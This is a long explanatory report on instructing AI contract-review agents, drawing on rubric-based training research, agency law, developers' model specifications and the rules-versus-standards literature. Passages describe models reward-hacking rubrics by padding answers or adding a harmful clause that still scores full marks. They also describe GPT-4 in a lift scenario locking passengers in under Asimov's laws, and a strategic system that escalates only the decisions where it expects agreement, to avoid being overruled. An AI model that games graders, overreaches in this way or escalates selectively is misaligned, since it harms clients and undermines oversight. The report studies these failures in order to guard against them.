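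The better grader solved only part of the problem. When the panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original's on 78.4%. On the panel's seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

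The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the grader to verify a claim or confirm that the answer avoids something carried 8.6%. During training, the success rate of the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the "contains" items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the others. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

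The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer could mislead. Even HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, puts 76.1% of its weight on "contains" items. Some of these items are also very easy to satisfy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites one that a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer, because it rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider.

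Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the model on a more balanced rubric. They also trained only once in each configuration. But the explanation fits the pattern of gains and losses well.

### A harmful redline with full marks

Suppose a vendor trains an agent to redline the invented company's liability clause and grades each attempt with four items:

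| Item | Points available | Short redline | Long redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a cap of at least 24 months' fees | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Contains an exception for data breaches | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Contains the contract's defined terms | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contains a comment explaining the change | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The long redline also adds a sentence to the contract: "Customer shall report any data breach to Supplier within 24 hours of its occurrence, failing which Supplier shall have no liability for that breach."

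The sentence undoes the exception for data breaches, though it looks like ordinary contract language. If a breach costs $4 million and the company discovers it after three days, the supplier owes nothing. Even if the insurer pays $3 million, the company loses $1 million, twice what the finance director will accept. Under the short redline, the supplier would have been liable for that $1 million.

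No item concerns new obligations on the customer, so even a perfect grader would give the long redline full marks. Training would then make redlines like it more common. The agent could have picked up the habit from other contracts. If many rubrics contain an item such as "contains a procedure for reporting breaches", adding the same sentence everywhere is an easy way to earn the point. Yang, Guo and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which a model opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy the item "well-organized".

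The same problem could affect product tests. Harvey's lists of what a competent edit would contain are a reasonable test of an agent that nobody has tuned to them, but the scores would mean less if Harvey repeatedly adjusted its agents to raise them.

The obvious fix is to subtract points for a new obligation. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) sets out a scoring formula with required items, bonus items and penalty-only items, which subtract points when an answer violates them and add none otherwise. But its instruction-following experiment used only required items, so it doesn't test the penalties. A 20-point penalty would lower the long redline's score to 80, below the short one's, but a five-point penalty would leave it ahead at 95. With more items in the rubric, the agent might make up even 20 points elsewhere.

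### Changing how the points combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to this kind of compensation. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points on easier items. The paper reports coverage and appropriateness scores for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed list for each case, which resembles what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

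| How the training score combined the items | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause.

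The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group and doesn't trigger the group's failure clause, which describes a flaw that spoils the answer regardless of what else it contains. In the liability clause example, one group worth 90 points could cover the cap, the data-breach exception and the defined terms. Its failure clause could be "the redline puts an obligation on the customer that the playbook doesn't call for". The short redline would still score 90, while the long one would score 10, for its comment.

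ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, so the trained model still scored well below the untrained one. Two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about which of the two models was better. The failure clauses contributed only about two points, and asking the grader for one overall grade worked just as well as using the groups. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that developers shouldn't score every item separately and add up the results.

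This is consistent with the benefit of narrow questions in PolicyGuard, because PolicyGuard's formula never lets a good answer to one question compensate for a breach found by another. Checklist feedback used a weighted sum and still improved its model, but it trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, which probably gave the model less opportunity to exploit the checklists than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would. The effect of the weighted sum also depended on the task in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where it made answers less appropriate in medicine, science and general dialogue but more appropriate in writing tasks.

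Another result suggests that rubrics are safer for choosing training examples than as a training target. A model was trained to imitate answers that a rubric had ranked best of six. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Those answers may have come from a stronger model, which would explain some of the gain.

The paper also describes a test that developers can run before training. The researchers made small edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 medical cases and measured how the score changed. Under the weighted sum, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A vendor could do the same with redlines by inserting the 24-hour sentence into good ones and checking whether their scores fall.

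### Attacking the checklist before training

That test works only if somebody thinks of the 24-hour sentence. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such cases. One model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies every item in the rubric. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the valid items are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

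In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks until the system added an item about the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a complete bad answer. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 items on one group of tests, up from 4.36.

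Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.9 to 33.6, compared with 30.2 for training on the rubrics written directly. These gains are encouraging, but the experiment didn't track whether quality eventually fell with longer training. The method also depends on its judge, because the repair will penalise good redlines if the judge wrongly flags a sensible term as a defect.

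Lawyers could test a playbook the same way, by asking a colleague to write the worst redline that still follows every rule. That redline would expose harm that no rule describes, which PolicyGuard's test passages don't do because they break a rule on purpose.

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer resources, called Rubric Dropout. It ignores a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. Dropping about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Quality still declined after its peak, but more slowly. Dropout also can't supply a missing item, so it wouldn't stop the agent from adding the 24-hour sentence.

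Another option is to stop training before quality falls, but the right moment varies. In the medical experiment, the baseline that dropout was compared with peaked in quality around step 240, whereas in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric visible, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. Once that gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped improving. The signal came within 100 steps of the best stopping point in all four of their main runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment built to test such detectors. Its grader has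 known biases, so researchers can identify when a model begins to exploit them.

Comparisons by people can help find what a checklist lacks. A lawyer who saw both redlines would choose the short one, even if nobody had written a rule about reporting deadlines. Whenever the lawyer prefers the redline with the lower checklist score, the vendor can ask why and add or reweight an item before the next round of training.

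## What an agent should do when its instructions run out

The invented company's playbook has no entry for payroll software, and the rubric for its liability clause had no item about reporting deadlines. The company can fill both gaps once it notices them, but the next supplier may propose something else that nobody thought of. No list that people have time to write will cover every case, so an agent also needs a way to decide what to do in the cases the list misses. Courts have long had to settle this question for human agents, and AI developers now write their own answers for models.

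### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a developer gives an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have accepted for decades that people can't normally write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what the parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop or the peas arrived rotten.

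Developers run into the same problem. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets collecting points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. Most of their reasons apply to a playbook as well:

| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in an AI system's objective | Example from the invented company |
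|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | Side effects the designer didn't foresee | No entry for payroll software |
| Drafting takes too much effort | Engineering takes too much effort | No entries for clauses that turn up once in 200 contracts |
| A court couldn't verify the condition | No known technique can teach the objective | "Accept a low cap if the supplier is careful" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the objective | A decision put off until the lawyers know more |
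| The parties leave the matter to a court | Developers leave it to a third party | Escalation to a lawyer |

Leaving a gap in the instructions on purpose can be sensible. Suppose the company has never seen a clause that lets a supplier train AI models on its customers' data. A rule written today would be a guess, and the lawyers will write a better one after handling five such clauses.

Gaps in instructions do less harm between people, because courts and shared norms fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract effectively contains an implied term about breaking things, which both sides could have predicted when they signed.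 A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term and will knock the vase over if it is in the way.

Language models have changed part of this since 2018. Current models have learned that people don't want their vases broken, and the models that Yang, Shi and colleagues tested often met requirements nobody had stated. But knowing the usual norm isn't always enough. If the boxes contain equipment for injured patients, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the people concerned would expect in each case, rather than systems with a fixed set of norms built in. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need something like this. A company's view of liability caps is harder to look up than a community's view of vases, so the agent will still have to get some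 of its information from the client.

Their survey of the economics also applies to how clients reward agents. If a contract can measure only part of the work, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, for example, encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Economists have shown that a weaker incentive, or none, can be better. The invented company would have been wiser not to rate its agent by the share of contracts with a 24-month cap, even though that number was easy to collect.

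### How agency law reads an instruction

The American test of reasonable understanding, introduced earlier, appears in section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The Restatement is a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't legislation, but courts cite it. The Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a federal case in which a court did so, a dispute over whether homeowners had to accept contract terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had opened.

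Under the section, reproduced in Open Casebook's free law textbook *Agency*, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty of loyalty.

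Suppose the supplier's draft contains two clauses that the playbook doesn't mention. One has the parties send formal notices by email. The other lets the supplier train AI models on the company's data. The agent can accept the first, because every review involves settling such details and few clients would want to hear about them. Accepting the second would give away something the company might never get back. The company also cares enough about its data to make data breaches non-negotiable in the playbook, so the agent can't reasonably take silence as permission. It could strike the clause and tell a lawyer, since proposing redlines is its job and the company can still give way later.

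Permission to accept one thing doesn't automatically extend to whatever comes attached to it. In an exercise from the textbook, a photographer's business manager believes that she may only endorse and deposit cheques. She receives one with a printed statement on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the payer. If her belief matches what the photographer meant, section 2.02 gives her no authority to release those claims. A contract agent would be in the same position if a supplier offered the 12-month cap in an amendment whose last line waived the company's existing claims.

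Following a rule literally can also defeat its purpose. Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse scheduling tool free for two years, with a liability cap of zero. The company's standard position is a cap of at least 24 months' fees, which a cap of zero literally meets because the fees are zero. But if the tool failed, the company could bear a loss of $1 million after insurance, twice the finance director's limit. The agent could not reasonably think this is the level of protection the lawyers prefer, so it has no authority to accept the offer and should escalate.

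The $50,000 scheduling contract is a harder case because its $100,000 cap looks ordinary. An agent that accepts the cap without knowing what a warehouse failure would cost, or how much the finance director will tolerate, has read the rule reasonably. The company is at fault because it never said what it wanted. If it had written those facts beside the rule, accepting the same cap would have been unreasonable. A client that records its reasons can therefore fairly expect more of its agent.

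A rule's purpose is a much weaker ground for exceeding an explicit limit. Under the playbook, every cap below 12 months goes to a lawyer. Suppose the agent concludes that a nine-month cap would suit the company because the price is so low. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. So the agent can recommend the deal but can't accept it.

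Instructions can also go out of date. The agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that agents have to interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. If the agent learns that the company's insurance now pays less, it shouldn't keep accepting 12-month caps just because nobody has updated the playbook.

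The company, not the agent, still judges what is good for the company. DeMott distinguishes an agent, who extends the principal's reach, from fiduciaries such as trustees, who take the beneficiary's place and act in the beneficiary's best interests. A trustee might decide that the scheduling tool was too risky and refuse to buy it, whereas an agent should warn the company about the $0.9 million and then let the company choose.

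Although software doesn't consent to act for anyone, as Riedl and Desai noted, a client can still use section 2.02 to judge how the agent read its instructions. But the section concerns only the agent and its principal. A supplier can rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. As DeMott notes, limits on an agent's authority don't bind outsiders who don't know about them. If courts treat software similarly, a supplier that has never seen the playbook might be able to hold the company to a nine-month cap that its agent accepted. Software that blocks the agent from accepting such a cap would protect the company better than a written instruction not to accept it.

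### Law as a stock of ready-made instructions

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that developers should teach AI systems the methods of law. Legislators and people who write contracts can't foresee every case, so they often use standards, which are broad requirements such as acting reasonably or in good faith. People learn what a standard requires by seeing it applied, and can then apply it to new facts. One of Nay's examples is fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that an agent or trustee owes. A client who could write "act as my fiduciary" and rely on the agent to understand it would not need many pages of rules about conflicts of interest.

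Nay presents law here as a way for people to communicate their goals, though it is more familiar as a deterrent. Law also provides a large record of standards applied to particular facts. When two people disagree about what a standard requires, a court can settle the matter, or legal experts can give an opinion. Nay thinks surveys and developers' own ethical beliefs lack comparable authority. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but argues that it is still the most legitimate source of a society's values that a computer could use.

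For this to help a client, models must be able to learn the standards. Current models can explain fiduciary duty, but applying it consistently to unfamiliar facts is harder, and in experiments described below, models often disagreed about broad principles. Experts can't always reliably settle such disagreements either, since the senior lawyers in Martin and colleagues' test disagreed with each other.

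Legal standards also may not closely track what a particular client wants. DeMott describes fiduciary duties as default rules that the law attaches to a whole category of relationships. They aren't an estimate of what a particular principal and agent would have agreed. Most principals probably do expect loyalty, which would rule out taking a supplier's money in return for accepting a low cap. But two equally loyal lawyers could disagree about whether an extra 12 months of cover is worth $15,000 a year to the invented company, since that depends on its finances and appetite for risk. Public law leaves even more open, because a zero cap may be legal even if it would ruin the company.

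Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise that penalties support the implied terms in human contracts, whereas Nay sets deterrence aside. They disagree less than they seem to about whether standards need enforcement, because penalties both show people what others expect and give them a reason to comply. A model can learn the meaning of loyalty from court opinions without the threat of a lawsuit, so Nay is right that a standard can convey what is expected without deterring anyone.

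An agent that knows what a client wants may still not do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when a system's objective differs from what people really want, it may do well on that objective at their expense. The agent that learned to add the 24-hour reporting deadline could probably explain why a loyal lawyer wouldn't, but its training had rewarded redlines like that one. Penalties help keep people compliant, but agents need training, testing and monitoring instead, perhaps with legal liability for the vendor. Enforcement also produces much of the record that Nay wants models to learn from, since courts issue opinions because somebody sued.

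### How differently models read the same principle

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much interpretations of written AI principles vary. They adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, turning each into a rule about what a response must do. They then had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations obeyed each rule.

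For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two of these rules, one requiring the response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring it to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

This measure is strict, because a single dissenting model counts as disagreement. Five models that each independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time would disagree in half of all conversations. But for them to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question.

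He and colleagues also used entropy, which takes account of how evenly the readers split. If a share p of them say that a response complies, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1. With five readers, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

They then wrote 12 methods for the models to use in interpreting the rules, based on those judges use. One kept narrowly to the rule's text, another followed its broader purpose, and the other ten were more specific. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no method. The benefit varied by rule, with many of the methods reducing disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helping with the one about humanity's benefit.

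By default, the models tended to read rules broadly. Their verdicts least resembled those produced by the omitted-case method, under which a reader adds nothing to what the text covers. These models are therefore inclined to apply a rule to cases its author left out. In one example, He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to obey Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe and let them out only later.

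A contract agent that read "data breaches never fall under the cap" this broadly might hold up a purchase over liability for a single lost password. The company could add a line to its playbook telling the agent to interpret the company's protections according to their purpose, but to follow the exact wording of any limits on the agent's own authority. This would match how agency law treats the free scheduling tool and the nine-month cap, although nobody seems to have tested such a line.

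The other remedy was to reword the rules. One model read each rule in all 12 ways, while a smaller model proposed new wording, using conversations on which the readers had disagreed. In one version, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round, and the researchers kept whichever produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning and also rewarded it for staying close to the original text. The table shows the entropy across 5,000 new conversations for five rules.

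| Original rule, in brief | Reworded rule, in brief | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
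| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The entropy would be 0.413 if one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 in every conversation. It would be 0.033 if this happened in about 8% of conversations and all 12 readings agreed in the rest.

The improvement is large, but some of it probably comes from the new rules requiring less. The first three rules originally required something positive, while their replacements only forbid something. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture. A cake recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it breaks the original rule. It clearly follows the new one, because it doesn't promote torture. Seven people compared the old and new wording, and for each rule in the table, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. The difference would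 still matter in a conversation about torture.

He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. The invented company could make every model agree about "12 months' fees" by changing the phrase to "fees paid in the previous 12 months", but the agents would then all apply the reading the company didn't intend. Someone with authority has to choose the meaning before the method can test whether the words convey it.

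The models were fairly small, and the principles were much vaguer than a typical playbook entry, so the percentages don't apply to contract review. Stronger models might agree more often, but Hart's debatable cases would remain.

Courts also limit disagreement in ways that don't depend on better wording. They follow earlier decisions, consult records of why legislators passed a law, and can refuse to apply a provision when the result would be absurd, as with the zero cap. He and his colleagues find few similar methods in how developers train models on written principles. A client could supply some of them with little effort by storing each lawyer's answer to an escalated case, along with the reason, where the agent can find it.

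### Rules and judgment in the developers' own documents

An agent's decisions always depend on the model developer's written guidance on how the model should behave, as well as on the client's playbook. The two best-known documents of this kind from developers combine fixed rules with judgment.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that its models are becoming smarter and taking actions with greater consequences. It therefore wants them to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can judge well where instructions don't address the situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new Model Spec centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

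Fixed limits still apply when an agent's instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If a vendor builds a contract agent on an OpenAI model and the invented company uses it as an ordinary customer, the vendor's settings can therefore restrict what the playbook can change. The update also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adjust to such evidence without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of a request.

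The passages that Mowshowitz quotes come close to DeMott's account of an agent. OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails when people most need its abilities, in cases they didn't fully anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, and shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. With the free scheduling tool, such a model would tell the company about the $1 million and wait for an answer.

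Mowshowitz thinks the document is solid overall but criticises its new examples. In many of them, the considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. That is a serious weakness in guidance meant for situations nobody anticipated, because a model or reader learns what a broad value requires largely from examples.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. In announcing the current constitution for Claude, it argues that models need to understand why their developers want certain behaviour. A model that has only learned specific rules may apply them mechanically where they don't fit, while one that understands the reasons can generalise to new situations. Anthropic keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives the example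 of a ban on helping with bioweapons. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep fixed rules for the most serious cases and want the AI to use judgment where its instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz thinks the rest of their guidance differs in kind, with OpenAI writing principles about how to act and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. The practical difference for a client is uncertain, because neither document was written for liability caps and neither company's explanation compares how the two approaches perform.

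Neither document makes the model a fiduciary of the client in the full legal sense. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, whose comments appear in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says that Claude's constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and of the businesses that build on the model. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, unless the principal gives informed consent to an exception. Because the constitution is published, a client can at least learn this order of priorities before handing over any work.

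### Why judgment is harder to audit

Anthropic concedes that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. For a client, this is the main objection to relying on judgment. An auditor can check whether an agent obeyed the 12-month rule by dividing the cap by the annual fees. But to check whether the agent was right to escalate a free tool or accept an unfamiliar clause, the auditor has to establish what information the agent had, how it interpreted its instructions and whether a reasonable agent could have interpreted them that way. The agent's explanation helps, but it may not describe what produced the decision.

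Publishing the principles solves only part of this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a clear public framework for how models should behave, and Shany says Claude's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency because its definitions, examples and ranked priorities help outsiders interpret the model's decisions. But Shany also notes that many parts of it state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, which leaves an auditor with less to compare a decision against. Both documents also describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what the models do. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, concludes that users can find out how closely a model follows the Spec only by testing the model in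 use.

A program can check the cap in each of 1,000 contracts, but a lawyer may have time to examine only 50 of the agent's judgment calls. If the agent were wrong 6% of the time, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). Finding no errors in such a sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 6%, but it can't show that the rate is below 1%.

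As a cheaper first check, the company could use the method from He and colleagues and give several models the same clause, playbook and background facts to see whether they agree about what the agent was allowed to do. An even split would mean the instructions hadn't settled the matter, so the agent should probably have escalated it, whatever it decided. Agreement would prove less, because models trained on similar text can share a misreading.

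An auditor can't judge an agent only by how often it asks for help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input could indicate that its objective matches its user's, because a well-matched system loses little by being overruled. But they warn that a strategic system could ask mainly about decisions where it expects agreement and make the others on its own. An agent could produce the same pattern without intending to, by escalating every unusual notice clause and never recognising that a zero cap needs review. An auditor therefore has to examine some of the cases that the agent didn't escalate.

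## When to write a rule, rely on judgment or ask

For any kind of clause, the invented company can write a rule, leave the decision to the agent's judgment, or have the agent ask a lawyer. Writing a rule takes lawyers' time before the first contract arrives. Judgment needs little preparation, but the agent has to work out the answer again in every contract and may get it wrong. Asking interrupts a lawyer. The best choice depends largely on how often the clause turns up and how much harm a mistake would do.

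### How often the case comes up

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice for lawmakers. He distinguished rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers settle the question before anyone drives, whereas a ban on excessive speed is a standard because a court settles it afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to study the question in advance, but a standard takes more work each time it applies, since drivers have to predict what a court would say and the court then has to decide. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a question comes up.

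The same reasoning gives the company a break-even point. Let F be the cost of writing and maintaining a rule, j the cost of deciding one case by judgment and r the cost of deciding it by the rule, with the average cost of mistakes included in both. The rule pays for itself after this many cases:

n = F ÷ (j − r)

If F is $3,000, j is $40 and r is $10, a rule breaks even after 100 cases. At 50 contracts a year, that would take two years for a clause that appears in every contract and 400 years for one that appears once in 200 contracts.

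The rule also has to stay correct long enough to save money. If the company's policy changes after 18 months, the rule will have applied to only 75 contracts, and the company will have spent $750 more than it would have by relying on judgment.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides its content. A rule can be as detailed as its author likes, though people often think of rules as crude. The company's rule failed on the $50,000 scheduling contract because it was too simple, and the better version, with a minimum of $500,000, is also a rule. A company that dislikes the results of a rule should therefore try a more detailed one before relying on judgment.

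### How AI changes each term

AI makes it cheaper both to draft a rule and to decide a case without one, so it could move the break-even point either way. The invented figures below split the cost of each case into the work of reviewing the clause and the average cost of mistakes.

| Who does the work | F | j | r | Cases to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | $3,000 | $25 work + $15 mistakes | $5 work + $5 mistakes | 100 |
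| AI, with lawyers approving the rules | $600 | $1 work + $15 mistakes | $1 work + $5 mistakes | 60 |
| The same, with more accurate AI judgment | $600 | $1 work + $6 mistakes | $1 work + $5 mistakes | 600 |

Once reviewing a clause costs about a dollar with or without the rule, the rule's only remaining advantage is fewer or less costly mistakes. In the second row, this advantage is worth $10 a case, so the rule recovers its cost in a little over a year. In the third row, it is worth $1 a case, and recovering the cost takes 12 years. Better judgment therefore makes many rules not worth writing, even when a model can draft them almost for free.

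F won't fall to zero, though, because somebody still has to supply the facts behind each rule and notice when they change.

### What the average leaves out

The finance director would consider one loss of $1 million worse than a thousand losses of $1,000, although the totals are the same. Suppose the agent overlooks a missing data-breach exception in one more contract per thousand when it relies on judgment than when it follows a rule, and each oversight costs $1 million. The rule then saves an average of $1,000 a contract, so if it costs $3,000, it pays for itself after three contracts. The company should want the rule even if it reviews only two, because one such loss is twice what it can absorb.

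People can also only write a rule for a wish they can state. A lawyer may see at once that a comment to the supplier is too aggressive but be unable to say why. If asked for a rule, the lawyer might write "be firm but friendly", which still leaves the agent to use its judgment. The agent would probably learn more from ten comments that the lawyer has corrected.

Other wishes are easy to state but hard to check. Two reviewers could look at the same accounts and disagree about whether the agent followed the rule "Accept a lower cap if the supplier is financially sound." The company would do the work of writing the rule but get little of the predictability that makes rules useful.

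Finally, a rule helps if somebody has to explain a decision to a director, an auditor or a regulator. This matters for decisions about liability but hardly at all for the tone of a comment.

### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists have compared explicit rules with judgment since the 1950s. They call it mechanical prediction when a formula combines the facts about a case, and clinical prediction when an expert weighs them without one. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that had tried both. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

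The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared ways of choosing the weights in formulas that multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. The usual method, regression, chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes compared it with much cruder methods. One fitted the weights to a human judge's predictions instead of the outcomes. Another put all the facts on a common scale and gave them equal weight. A third picked weights at random but kept the direction of each fact's effect, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

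The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched what happened, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The regression figures come from tests on cases not used to choose the weights.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
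| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In every row, a formula that imitated the judges predicted better than the judges did. Formulas with random weights did about as well or better, so the judges' sense of which facts mattered most added little. This weakens the usual explanation that the imitating formula did better because it applied the judges' policy without their lapses. According to Dawes, the judges contributed their knowledge of which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. People are good at this but bad at combining the facts.

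In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

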